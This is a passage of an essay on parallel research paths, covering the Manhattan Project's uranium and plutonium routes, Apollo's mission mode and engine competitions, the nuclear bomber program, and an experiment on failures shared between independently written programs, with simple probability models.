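Meanwhile, uranium separation was behind schedule. *The Early Materials Program* (Seidel, Baym and colleagues, 1993) attributes part of the delay in gaseous diffusion to the difficulty of finding a suitable barrier and part to poor coordination between the engineering company Kellogg and the researchers at Columbia University. The electromagnetic plant was also in trouble. By the summer of 1944 the project did not have enough uranium for the gun it had built, and it had no weapon that could use the plutonium it expected to have.

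### Switching, adding and combining

According to Lenfle, the project's leaders then moved people from one path to another, added a path they had earlier rejected, and combined paths that had been competing.

Oppenheimer made the first change, reorganising the whole laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The uranium gun needed fewer researchers because by July it was mostly an engineering problem. The newcomers to implosion could build on the backup group's earlier work, including suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann in the fall of 1943, though some scientists still doubted that implosion could work.

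The hardest problem was making the explosives crush the plutonium evenly from every side. The design needed carefully shaped charges, detonators that fired together, and a source that released neutrons at the right moment. Los Alamos used several overlapping approaches to each of these components too. The laboratory probably settled the design on 28 February 1945, and it tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July.

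Oppenheimer stopped the work on purifying plutonium for the gun but told Groves that the measurements behind the decision were new and might have been misinterpreted. For the next month, he wanted to be able to restart the work without losing more than a month, so no essential people or equipment were to leave the project permanently during that period. This was an inexpensive way to keep the option open while he checked the measurements.

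The second change began in June 1944, when Oppenheimer suggested that Groves look again at thermal diffusion. This method separates uranium by placing it in liquid form between a hot and a cold surface, so that the lighter atoms gradually collect near the hot one. Philip Abelson had been working on the method for the Navy. According to the history page *More Uranium Research*, in early 1942 he had few positive results and had lost all contact with the committee running the atomic project.

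Liquid thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb by itself, but Oppenheimer realised that it could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. Groves hired the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson to build twenty-one copies of the Navy's experimental plant in ninety days. The copies began production in early 1945.

Slight enrichment was useful because the electromagnetic plant had to process all the uranium it received, including more than a hundred unwanted atoms for each atom of U-235. Raising the proportion of U-235 in the incoming uranium from 0.72 to 0.90 percent puts 25 percent more of it in each ton. If the plant handles the same tonnage and recovers the same fraction, it produces 25 percent more U-235 without additional cells.

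The project could also add thermal diffusion quickly because the Navy had kept developing it. If the Navy had deferred to the atomic program's judgment in 1942, Abelson might have had no plant for the project to copy two years later. A program's managers can keep funding a path they have rejected, but they may be less likely to do so than an outside funder who disagrees with them or wants the technology for another purpose.

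Thermal diffusion led directly to the third change, running the plants in sequence. At first, the thermal plant and, once it began production, the gaseous diffusion plant both supplied the electromagnetic plant. In February 1945 the committee planning production worked out a better order, sending uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. By April gaseous diffusion was working well enough to confirm the plan.

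The plants fitted together easily because each took in uranium and produced uranium with a higher proportion of U-235. Engineers could change the order of the plants without redesigning the processes. They could not have combined the gun and implosion designs this way. Lenfle therefore suggests that paths are easier to combine when the components are modular, meaning that they connect through a few well-defined interfaces.

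He thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route, which may slightly overstate the case. The electromagnetic plant could also process natural uranium, so without the other plants the U-235 would probably have arrived later rather than not at all. But the project had a deadline, and late material could have been almost as bad as none.

Combining methods also changes what counts as success for a path. In the formulas for parallel paths, a method fails if it cannot produce the whole component. Thermal diffusion failed by that standard, since it could not make bomb-grade uranium. It was still valuable, because a method that does one stage well can improve the others. Managers who judge each path only by whether it can do the whole job may discard such methods.

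### What compatibility is worth

The plutonium crisis also shows how much the value of parallel paths depends on which parts fit together. Suppose a program has two materials and two ways of assembling a bomb, each with an independent 0.5 chance of being ready in time. If either material works with either method, the program needs at least one of each:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56

A program with only one material and one method would have a 0.25 chance of success. The two extra paths seem to more than double that chance.

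Now suppose that plutonium works only with implosion, while uranium works with either method. If implosion succeeds, the program needs just one of the materials, which gives it a 0.75 chance. If implosion fails, it needs both uranium and the gun, which gives it a 0.25 chance. The overall chance is

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50

Finally, suppose each material has its own method and cannot use the other. There are then two separate chains, each with a 0.25 chance of success, and the program fails only if both do:

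1 − 0.75² = 0.44

In 1944, the Manhattan Project was closer to having interchangeable parts than to running two complete, independent programs. One of its bombs used uranium and a gun, and the other used plutonium and implosion, but uranium can also work in an implosion bomb, as China showed with its first nuclear test in 1964.

The table shows what implosion adds in each situation, assuming the program pursues both materials throughout. It also covers the case where neither material works in a gun.

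| Which parts fit | Gun only | Gun and implosion |
|---|---|---|
| Either material works with either method | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Plutonium works only with implosion | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Uranium works only with the gun, plutonium only with implosion | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Both materials work only with implosion | 0 | 0.38 |

Incompatibility between a material and a bomb design makes the program less likely to succeed, but it can make the backup design more valuable. If either material works in either design, adding implosion raises the chance of success by 0.19. If plutonium doesn't work in the gun design, adding implosion raises the chance by 0.25, because hundreds of millions of dollars of plutonium production add nothing to the chance of getting a bomb unless the much smaller implosion effort also succeeds.

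The backup also limits the damage if the program learns late that two parts do not fit together. The discovery about plutonium would lower the chance of success from 0.38 to 0.25 with only the gun, but only from 0.56 to 0.50 with implosion as well. The laboratory could not find out early whether plutonium would work in the gun, because it did not yet have representative plutonium to test, but it could pursue a second method that tolerated more stray neutrons. A method that accepts a wider range of inputs is worth more than its own chance of success suggests, because it also protects against mistakes about the other components.

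These figures give every part the same odds, which was no longer true by the summer of 1944. Suppose, to simplify, that the uranium gun and the supply of plutonium were now certain, while uranium separation had a chance u of being ready in time and implosion had a chance i. The project would then succeed with chance

1 − (1 − u)(1 − i)

If the uranium and plutonium routes each had an independent 0.5 chance of success, the project would have a 0.75 chance. Raising either route's chance to 0.7 would increase the project's to 0.85, and raising both would increase it to 0.91. Oppenheimer and Groves worked to improve both routes. They added thermal diffusion to strengthen the weak part of the uranium chain and moved staff to strengthen the weak part of the plutonium chain. More work on the gun design would have helped very little.

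### Money, urgency and authority

The project's success does not by itself show that parallel paths were responsible. Uranium and plutonium bombs were both ready by early August 1945, so either effort could have produced a bomb by then without the other. We also do not know how quickly a single route would have progressed if it had received all the engineers, materials and attention that the others used.

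It is hard to name a single choice that would clearly have been better than keeping several routes. A planner who followed the early rankings might have chosen the centrifuge, which was not ready in time. Gaseous diffusion, the reviewers' favourite in late 1942, was not proven until April 1945. The pile delivered plutonium, but a planner who backed only the pile and the gun would have been left with no bomb. Given what people knew in 1942, keeping several routes seems sensible to me, even if one would have been enough. I base this on how unstable the rankings were, not on the fact that the bombs worked.

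Besides insuring against the failure of any one route, the parallel routes gave the project more material. The Military Policy Committee wanted one powerful bomb and the ability to follow it with others. Each uranium plant added to the supply, and plutonium let the project build more bombs than uranium alone would have allowed.

The project had plenty of money but had to compete for materials and workers. Conant told Groueff in an interview that the bomb could never have been built had Groves not won top priority over other important war work. In December 1942, the committee had warned that without the highest priorities, delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort. By then Britain had no large-scale program at home and was sending some of its scientists to Canada to work on one part of the problem. A funder with a fixed budget faces a harder choice, because each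 new path may slow the existing ones.

The urgency rested partly on a mistaken fear that Germany was ahead. In 1942 Bush thought it might well be, although the committee admitted that its comparisons were close to pure speculation. Germany never came near to building a bomb. The fear was reasonable at the time, but it led the Americans to treat each month of delay as very dangerous. If they had been less worried about delay, they might have built pilot plants first and dropped more routes before paying for full-scale production.

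Central authority mattered most in 1944. Oppenheimer could reassign a laboratory in two weeks, and Groves could order a new plant and change what the existing ones did. Few others could have seen the need for these changes, because secrecy rules kept most scientists to their own part of the work. Conant remembered that he and Richard Tolman, Groves's other scientific adviser, were the only scientists who could visit all the sites. Secrecy may have kept the separate teams' ideas more independent, but it also made the teams less likely to notice that their methods could be combined. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium so staff could learn how their work fitted together.

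Other large projects with strong government support managed uncertainty differently. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile program, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. Apollo's managers also had a deadline and a large budget, but they chose a single way of flying to the Moon.

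## Apollo: one mission mode, competing engines

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. Apollo, the NASA program that did this, needed a rocket, a spacecraft, a lander and an engine for each stage of the trip. Its managers also had to choose a mission mode, the sequence of launches, dockings and landings that would get a crew there and back. They compared several modes on paper and built one. For two of the engines, they eventually paid separate companies to develop competing designs.

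### Three ways to reach the Moon

In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would send a large spacecraft straight to the lunar surface, carrying the rocket stage and fuel it needed to fly home. According to NASA's *60 years ago*, this required a new rocket called Nova, with nearly twice the thrust of the Saturn V that eventually carried Apollo. Most engineers doubted that anyone could develop it in time.

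Earth-orbit rendezvous would land the same kind of large spacecraft, but several Saturn rockets would carry up its parts and fuel. The parts would join in Earth orbit before leaving for the Moon. NASA could then do without Nova, but a single failed launch could ruin the mission.

Lunar-orbit rendezvous needed only one Saturn V to send the crew into orbit around the Moon. Two astronauts would then descend in a small lander while the third waited in the command module, the capsule that would take them all home. The lander would later fly back up and dock. If it could not, its crew would be stranded 240,000 miles from Earth with no possible rescue.

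The main attraction of the third plan was its low weight. To change its speed by Δv, a rocket with exhaust velocity v needs a starting mass of

e^(Δv/v)

for each unit of mass it delivers. With the specifications of the lander NASA later built, this is about 2.0 for the trip down and 1.9 for the trip back up. Each kilogram that makes the round trip therefore requires nearly 4 kilograms in lunar orbit, even ignoring the weight of the tanks and engines. A kilogram that waits in orbit requires only one. Lunar-orbit rendezvous leaves the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home in orbit, since neither is any use on the surface. James Hansen, in a 1995 NASA monograph on the decision, recounts that William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, calculated the benefit in early 1960. He found that the mission could save half its total weight or more.

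### Studying several modes, building one

At the start of 1962, NASA's two main centers for human spaceflight disagreed on the mission mode. Engineers at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston had come to favor lunar-orbit rendezvous. Wernher von Braun's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, which was responsible for the rockets, preferred earth-orbit rendezvous. Brainerd Holmes, who directed human spaceflight from headquarters, asked his deputy Joseph Shea to recommend a mode and bring the centers together.

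According to *Chariots for Apollo* (1979), NASA's official history by Courtney Brooks, James Grimwood and Loyd Swenson, Shea thought Houston's weight estimates were too low and doubted that Huntsville had studied lunar-orbit rendezvous thoroughly. He had each mode's advocates present their case to the others, and headquarters hired the aerospace company Chance Vought to make an independent study.

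In a small study, Chance Vought estimated that the lander would weigh 13,600 kilograms, rather than the 9,000 Houston wanted. Shea used the higher figure when comparing the modes. The error would have been much more expensive to discover after engineers had designed the rocket and spacecraft around the lower figure.

NASA's preferred mission mode also changed. In April, deputy administrator Hugh Dryden told Congress that the agency was betting on earth-orbit rendezvous. Holmes said lunar-orbit rendezvous was interesting but considered too hazardous. On 7 June, after his staff spent six hours arguing for earth-orbit rendezvous, von Braun surprised them by endorsing lunar-orbit rendezvous. NASA's leaders agreed on it before the end of the month.

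Shea's staff estimated that lunar-orbit rendezvous would cost $9.2 billion, against $10.6 billion for either alternative, and allow a landing six to eight months sooner. These estimates deserve some caution because, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, Shea and Holmes were already convinced of lunar-orbit rendezvous when the staff prepared them. Von Braun may also have had nontechnical reasons for supporting the plan. It needed fewer rockets, which meant less work for his center in Huntsville, and in May Shea had suggested to him that the center could take on later projects such as a lunar base and a roving vehicle.

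If the estimates were even roughly right, the studies were well worth doing. They took about half a year, during which work on other parts of Apollo continued. The mode they identified was expected to save $1.4 billion and at least that much time compared with the mode NASA had favoured in April.

### Why a second mode would have cost so much

Keeping both forms of rendezvous available was becoming harder for NASA. North American Aviation was designing the service module, which would travel attached to the command module and carry the spacecraft's main engine, to work with either one. In March managers noted that this would add more weight and complexity as the design became more detailed. Walter Williams, Houston's associate director, reported that indecision was delaying several parts of the spacecraft program, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Apollo LM*. When von Braun changed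 sides in June, he warned that without a clear decision very soon, the chances of reaching the Moon that decade would "fade away rapidly".

He also thought lunar-orbit rendezvous would be easier to manage. A separate lander would let one group of engineers concentrate on landing on the Moon and another on returning through Earth's atmosphere. The centers and their contractors would have less to coordinate in a program that already had what he called a "frightening number" of interfaces.

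In a memorandum of 10 July 1962, NASA formally approved lunar-orbit rendezvous and the immediate development of a lander. It also ordered urgent studies of a backup that would use earth-orbit rendezvous and a two-man capsule, designed for direct ascent as well if possible. At a press conference the next day, NASA administrator James Webb called the choice tentative. Holmes said the time had come to decide on at least the prime mode. *Chariots for Apollo* suggests that Webb may have been making a concession to President Kennedy's science adviser, whose committee was still challenging the decision. The backup never went beyond studies, and all six landings used lunar-orbit rendezvous.

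The mission mode was part of Apollo's architecture, the plan that determines which components a program needs and how they fit together. Hedging the mode would have differed from hedging a component, because NASA would have had to pay for much of a second program. To prepare both forms of rendezvous for flight, it would have needed a small lander for one and a much larger landing craft for the other, along with equipment for assembling or refuelling a spacecraft in Earth orbit. Other teams would have had to design their parts twice or make one design fit both plans.

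The protection would also have been incomplete. Von Braun had ranked four modes, including a lighter version of direct ascent, and three of them depended on the Saturn C-5, which NASA later renamed the Saturn V. If that rocket had failed, all three modes would have failed.

A rough calculation shows how these two problems combine. In 1965, a senior Apollo official put the program's price at $20 billion. Suppose a landing was worth that much, the parts common to both modes had a 0.7 chance of being ready in time, and each mode's own parts had an independent 0.9 chance. A second mode would then raise the program's chance of success from 0.63 to 0.69, which would be worth about $1.3 billion. If a tenth of the $10.6 billion estimate for earth-orbit rendezvous was for parts the chosen mode did not need, the backup would cost $1.1 billion and barely pay for itself. If half was for such parts, the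 backup would cost $5.3 billion, about four times what it was worth.

This calculation leaves out von Braun's main worry, the delay from dividing engineers between two plans. Studying a second mode caused much less of both problems, because a paper design does not need its own lander or launch crew.

### Two engines for the descent

The lander's descent engine was a much better candidate for a parallel path. It had to run at any level from full thrust to a tenth of it, so that the crew could brake from orbit and then hover while they looked for somewhere to land. No crew had flown on an engine that could do this. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *LM Descent Propulsion* records that Grumman, the company building the lander, called a second development program essential because the descent stage was the lander's "biggest development problem".

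The difficulty was in the injector, which sprays fuel and oxidizer into the combustion chamber. If its openings have a fixed size, the pressure difference across them falls with the square of the flow. At a tenth of the flow, only a hundredth of the pressure difference remains, so the liquids may mix badly and burn unevenly. Rocketdyne, Grumman's first choice to build the engine, planned to keep the fixed openings and add helium to the propellants at low thrust to keep them burning efficiently.

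Space Technology Laboratories (STL), which had lost the original competition, proposed changing the size of the openings instead. A sliding sleeve in the injector moved together with the valves that controlled the flow. In *Remembering the Giants*, a collection of talks by Apollo's engine builders, Elverum explains that the valves set the amount and proportions of the propellants while the sleeve kept the pressure right for mixing them, so his team could improve each function without disrupting the other.

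Elverum, who led STL's work, had throttled a small version of the engine over a twenty-to-one range. Doubters thought combustion would be unstable in a chamber wide enough for the lander. To test this, his team built a heavy steel chamber of the right diameter and set off small bombs inside it while the engine was running. The customers, NASA and Grumman, sent officials who arrived before the team had fired the engine, so they watched the first test. The engine settled down within about ten milliseconds, and STL won the backup contract, worth $18.7 million.

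Houston had told Grumman to run the two programs side by side and select the better engine. Both engines had to meet the same requirements for thrust, throttling and propellants, so Grumman could keep designing the rest of the lander during the competition. Rocketdyne's engine came out 30 centimeters longer than Grumman had originally allowed, so the interface was not completely settled, but nobody needed to build a second lander.

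The managers expected tests to show which company to choose. William Rector, who worked on the lander in Houston, recalled in *Chariots for Apollo* that they thought one company "would stub his toe real quick", but neither did. In December 1964 a committee of propulsion experts visited both and found their progress nearly identical. Grumman chose Rocketdyne on 5 January 1965. Thirteen days later a five-member NASA board reversed the decision and picked STL, although Houston rarely overruled a prime contractor on a subcontract.

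The board thought STL could give the engine more management attention and better resources, without interference from similar projects. Rocketdyne was also making small engines for the command module and for Gemini, the two-man flight program that preceded Apollo, and Gemini's manager was having trouble getting reliable ones. Cancelling Rocketdyne's descent engine might therefore help both of those projects.

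Two NASA accounts differ on whether there was also a technical reason. Hammock, Currie and Fisher (1973), in *Apollo Experience Report*, say that NASA chose STL's design mainly because helium injection had serious problems with combustion instability and performed worse at low thrust. They wrote this eight years later and may have made the choice sound clearer than it was. But the board also had a technical comparison by Houston's propulsion division, which may have found differences that the visiting committee did not consider decisive. The safest conclusion is that both engines looked workable, STL's may have had a modest technical advantage, and management capacity helped decide between them.

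The parallel work lasted about eighteen months. Grumman estimated that Rocketdyne's canceled program would cost about $25 million in all, according to NASA's chronology, *The Apollo Spacecraft*. If a landing was worth $20 billion, spending $25 million on a second engine was worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of a landing by at least 0.125 percentage points. An increase that small seems easy to achieve, given how new the throttling problem was.

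NASA ended the competition before it had seen all the likely problems. Grumman later reported trouble with the chosen engine's weight, valves, throttle mechanism, chamber erosion and combustion stability, and warned that these problems could delay the first lander. Elverum, however, said the engine never had a sustained instability in any test or flight. STL had to fix the remaining faults with no competing engine in reserve, and delivered its first flight engine in August 1966.

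### The engine with no second chance

The ascent engine would lift the astronauts off the Moon. If the descent engine failed on the way down, they could use the ascent engine to return to orbit, but if the ascent engine failed on the surface, they could not leave. A spare was too heavy for the lander to carry. Harmon explains in *Remembering the Giants* that NASA therefore made the engine as simple as possible. It ran at one fixed thrust, pointed in one fixed direction, and burned propellants that ignited on contact. It also had duplicate valves, since the valves were the parts most likely to fail.

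This simplicity probably made a second development program seem unnecessary. In 1963 Grumman gave the work, under an $11.2 million contract, to Bell Aerosystems, which had built the engine for Agena, an uncrewed rocket stage. For about a year Grumman and Bell used test standards left over from Agena, until a manager in Houston noticed that they were too lax for an engine that would carry people.

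The stricter tests checked for combustion instability, in which pressure waves in the chamber grow until they damage the engine. Engineers set off a small explosive inside the running engine to see whether it returned to normal quickly enough, and Bell's engine did not. By January 1965, several major redesigns of the injector had failed to fix the problem, and the engine's estimated development cost had risen from $20 million to about $34 million in four months. Bell then added baffles, which are metal dividers on the face of the injector that interrupt the waves.

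Bell also misunderstood some of its own tests. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021) describes one in which the engine accidentally kept running after it became unstable, badly damaging its injector. Nobody could then tell whether damaged hardware had caused the instability or resulted from it, and engineers wrongly blamed the hardware. Bell had few spare parts and instruments for checking, and it had sent two new injector designs into production before firing either one.

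By 1967 the descent engine was in its final qualification tests, while the ascent engine had not started its own. NASA's leaders still thought Bell had a good chance of fixing the ascent engine's injector, but they asked other companies for a backup in June and gave Rocketdyne the go-ahead in August. The new injector had to fit the components Bell had already developed, so NASA had a second path to the failing part, with a known interface to the rest of the engine.

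Rocketdyne also used baffles, but added acoustic cavities, small slots around the edge of the injector that weaken the pressure waves. Its engineers had found the effect by accident in a company-funded project around 1965. They had left a gap around an injector to keep it from cracking a brittle chamber as the injector expanded, and the engine ran more smoothly with a larger gap. The idea came from work outside the program, like the Navy's thermal diffusion plant in the Manhattan Project.

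Harmon, then a junior engineer, ran the stability tests in two shifts a day, with a third shift to clean up. In the first phase, which tested the design's feasibility, Rocketdyne built 12 injectors and ran 872 tests, including 302 for stability. When the team blocked the cavities to check that they had caused the improvement, the first bomb made the engine unstable. Rocketdyne could afford to damage equipment and find out why it failed, which Bell often could not.

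According to Harmon, who was proud of his own company's work, Rocketdyne caught up with Bell in nine months despite Bell's head start of about four years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bell, because Rocketdyne was much larger and began after Bell had developed the valves and chamber and shown that the injector was the main problem. A late backup can be quicker because the first team has already found out what is difficult.

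Choosing between the engines was still difficult. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program in Houston, wrote in May 1968 that Rocketdyne's engine was clearly better if only stability mattered. But it had trouble starting smoothly, and he expected that fitting it into the lander would take "extraordinary efforts". Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, had warned the previous December that people might be underestimating the work of integrating it. By May he feared that even small improvements to the engine could delay all of Apollo.

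Low had good reason to worry about small changes. Bell had mostly used one version of its injector for qualification tests and another for stability tests, and the two were supposed to differ only in how they were welded. When engineers first bomb-tested the qualification version, it became unstable. Low banned any further change without formal approval, though he did not claim that the welding was responsible. Because the injector was so sensitive, a successful test of one version was weak evidence that even a very similar version would pass.

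On 28 May NASA and Grumman considered keeping Bell's whole engine or combining Bell's work with Rocketdyne's. Low chose to have Rocketdyne put its injector into Bell's engine and deliver the complete assembly, according to *The Apollo Spacecraft*. The combined engine kept Bell's valves and thrust chamber and changed only the injector. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that it had passed 53 tests by mid-June. McCutcheon dates the end of its qualification to 11 July, and the engine worked on all six landings.

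The rescue was possible partly because Rocketdyne had designed its injector to fit Bell's hardware from the start. If the backup had been a different engine, Low would have had to choose between an unstable engine that fitted the lander and a stable one that might not.

### When to start a backup

NASA refused a backup for another part of the lander, the sixteen small thrusters that would keep it pointing in the right direction. In the first half of 1964, tests showed that pressure and temperature could rise so fast at ignition that the thruster exploded. Grumman asked to develop a replacement with another company, but NASA's Houston center refused. Marquardt, the original maker, then solved the problem by adding a small tube inside the thruster where combustion could begin more gently.

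The refusal was reasonable, though one success does not prove it was right. Engineers could see exactly when the fault occurred and could test small thrusters relatively easily. The first crewed Apollo flight, then planned for 1967, was also nearly three years away, so Houston would probably have had time to try another company if Marquardt had failed.

The table compares the four decisions.

| Part | Rival path | Time | Cost | Outcome |
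|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission mode | Studies only | About 6 months before the choice | Small study contracts | NASA built one mode |
| Descent engine | Started in 1963 | About 18 months in parallel | About $25 million for the losing engine | NASA chose the backup |
| Ascent engine | Started in August 1967 | 11 months to qualification | A second injector program, on top of Bell's rising costs | NASA combined the two designs |
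| Thruster | Refused in 1964 | No parallel work | Marquardt's repair only | Marquardt fixed the fault |

An early backup is a parallel strategy and a late one is a series strategy, so the choice again depends on the cost of delay. Let c be the cost of the backup, r the chance that the first path gets into trouble, and D the cost of the extra delay from starting the backup late. An early start costs c, while waiting costs r(c + D) on average. Starting early is therefore cheaper when

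D > c(1 − r)/r

Suppose the backup costs $25 million, as Rocketdyne's descent engine did. If the first path has an even chance of getting into trouble, starting the backup early is worthwhile when the delay from waiting would cost more than $25 million. If the chance is only one in ten, the delay has to cost more than $225 million. Spreading $20 billion over the eight years from Kennedy's speech to the first landing gives about $200 million a month. Even if delaying the whole program cost only half that per month, an early backup for a component with a one-in-ten chance of trouble would be worthwhile if waiting would delay the landing by more than about ten weeks.

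A cheaper backup needs much less justification. In January 1965, the month NASA ended the descent-engine competition, its Houston center arranged for the David Clark Company to develop a rival to Hamilton Standard's space suit for $176,000. If the first suit had a one-in-ten chance of developing problems, avoiding $1.76 million in delay costs would have justified the second one.

The delay caused by starting a backup late depends on how much time is left. A backup that takes a year causes no delay if the program will not need the part for three. This favours waiting at first, as with the thruster, but the advantage disappears as the date approaches. Managers should therefore reconsider a decision to do without a backup when the schedule or the test results change.

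For the ascent engine, both had changed by 1967. At the outset, NASA and Grumman could reasonably have thought that a simple engine from an experienced maker was unlikely to need a backup. That became much harder to believe after Bell's injector failed the stricter stability tests in January 1965. NASA could have hired a second company then and had up to two and a half more years to choose between the two engines. But Rocketdyne was already short of capacity, and its engineers had not yet discovered what acoustic cavities could do, so an earlier backup might have had the same trouble as Bell's engine.

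In August 1967, NASA wanted to fly the first lander with a crew in 1968, but Rocketdyne needed eleven months for engine qualification alone. The lander's cracked structural parts, broken wiring and windows that failed in tests were other possible causes of delay. The lander first carried astronauts in March 1969, nine months before Kennedy's deadline.

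## When parallel paths fail for the same reason

Both of NASA's descent engines looked workable, so its managers could choose between them. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for reactors, also paid two companies to develop rival engines for a nuclear-powered bomber. When President Kennedy ended that program in 1961, no aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

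### Two engines for a nuclear bomber

A nuclear reactor could free a bomber from the limits that fuel puts on its range and flight time. Work on a nuclear-powered bomber began in 1946, and in 1951 two engine makers began pursuing different ways to carry heat from the reactor to a jet engine. General Electric's direct cycle sent air through the reactor, where the fuel elements heated it. Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle eventually used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to a second liquid-metal loop, which heated the air through radiators inside the jet engine.

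GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), an audit for Congress, puts the program's cost at about $1,040 million. About $563 million went to the direct cycle, about $280 million to the indirect cycle, and the rest to airframes and supporting research.

General Electric got further than Pratt & Whitney. In January 1956 it ran a jet engine on the ground using only heat from a reactor, and by January 1961 it had started two engines on nuclear power alone. Pratt & Whitney dropped a water-cooled reactor in 1954 and a reactor with circulating liquid fuel in 1957, then settled on solid fuel cooled by liquid lithium. By GAO's count, the company and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had spent about $48 million on the circulating-fuel design. Pratt & Whitney had not built a reactor of its own when the program ended.

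The two engines did have different weaknesses, which is what a funder wants from parallel paths. When the AEC compared them in November 1959, it noted that the direct cycle needed a large surface to heat the air, which meant a large reactor and a heavy shield to protect the crew from radiation. The indirect cycle used liquid metal, which transfers heat more efficiently, so its reactor could be smaller and its shield lighter. But the indirect cycle's coolant had never been used in a reactor, and its structural alloy was still under development. The AEC was not confident enough to choose. About two months later, a Defense Department advisory group found no fundamental limit that ruled out either engine and advised keeping both until tests in 1962.

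### What a third engine could have fixed

Other obstacles affected both engines. General Electric wrote in its summary of the work that high performance, low weight and small size required vast improvements in existing technology. In 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power and, if possible, fly faster than sound near its target. Detailed design work showed that the available materials would make the aircraft heavier than planned and shorten its supersonic dash. The government cancelled that version in December 1956.

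There was also no place to fly the aircraft. A crash could release radioactive material, so in December 1957 a safety committee recommended flying over the ocean from a coastal or island base. A year later the AEC decided not to allow test flights from its reactor station in Idaho, although the government had already spent about $780,000 designing a base there.

Meanwhile, the nuclear aircraft was becoming less useful. The Air Force's ballistic missile program had also started around 1946, and missiles offered another way to strike distant targets. Conventional aircraft were improving too. By 1958 the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, was proposing to use the nuclear aircraft as a flying missile launcher. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still saw considerable military potential in the aircraft but could not state a requirement for it. The next month, the deputy secretary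 of defense told Congress that it offered no substantial improvement over chemically fueled aircraft.

GAO found that competition from other defense programs kept changing the aircraft's priority. The program went through eight sets of objectives between April 1952 and March 1961. When Kennedy cancelled it, he said that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "very remote" and that reaching a first flight would have cost at least another $1 billion.

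The table shows which of these problems a third engine might have solved.

| Problem | Engines affected | Could a third engine have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Large reactor and heavy shield | Mainly the direct cycle | Yes, if its reactor was smaller |
| Untried coolant and alloy | Indirect cycle | Yes, if it used proven ones |
| Materials too weak or heavy | Both | Only if it made lower demands on them |
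| No agreed base for test flights | Both | No |
| Missiles and better conventional aircraft | Both | No |
| Changing objectives and budgets | Both | No, and it would have needed money too |

The Navy proposed a third engine in late 1955, and the Defense Department turned it down the following March. In December 1957 the Navy tried again, proposing to put a nuclear turboprop engine in the Princess, a British flying boat. The secretary of the Air Force objected that this engine would face much the same problems with materials and heat transfer, and harder ones with controls.

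He was probably right about the engine, but the Navy had also been interested in a less demanding aircraft, a slower seaplane with a less powerful reactor. This design would have put less strain on the materials and might have made it easier to find a test base. Changing the requirement could therefore have helped with problems that another engine for the same bomber would have shared.

Suppose each engine had an independent 0.5 chance of working, and there was a 0.2 chance that the conditions they shared (the materials, the test base and the military need) would all be met. Two engines would give the program a 0.15 chance of success, and a third would raise it only to 0.175. If the shared conditions were certain to be met, the third engine would raise the chance from 0.75 to 0.875.

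### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The reasons for failure in the aircraft program are mixed together, and nobody can rerun the program to separate them. Software allows a cleaner test because researchers can give many people the same task and count how often their programs fail together.

Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs on the same input and taking the majority's answer. This works best if the programs fail independently, meaning one program's failure on an input doesn't make the others more likely to fail on it. If three independent programs each failed on one input in a thousand, the majority would fail on only about three in a million.

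In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All 27 worked from one specification, which other researchers had already tried out and Knight and Leveson had corrected. The students could consult any reference book but not discuss the project with each other.

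Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared the program's 241 results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs.

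To see whether this could be chance, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more fail together is therefore

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the observed failure rates, this comes to about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the actual number. To measure how surprising the gap is, Knight and Leveson calculated

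z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the number of inputs and K the number of joint failures. A result above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and they got 100.51.

Failures shared by three or more programs are even harder to explain by chance. If the programs failed independently, such failures should occur on fewer than one input in a million. They occurred on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

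### Why separate programmers made the same mistakes

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more of the programs. For example, the students' programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases.

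Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes give different answers at the limited precision the programs used. This fault caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times, so programs can share a mistake without usually failing together.

Many joint failures also came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. A later analysis attributed the connection to what the programs were calculating for that particular input. Comparing lists of faults would therefore have missed some of the dependence.

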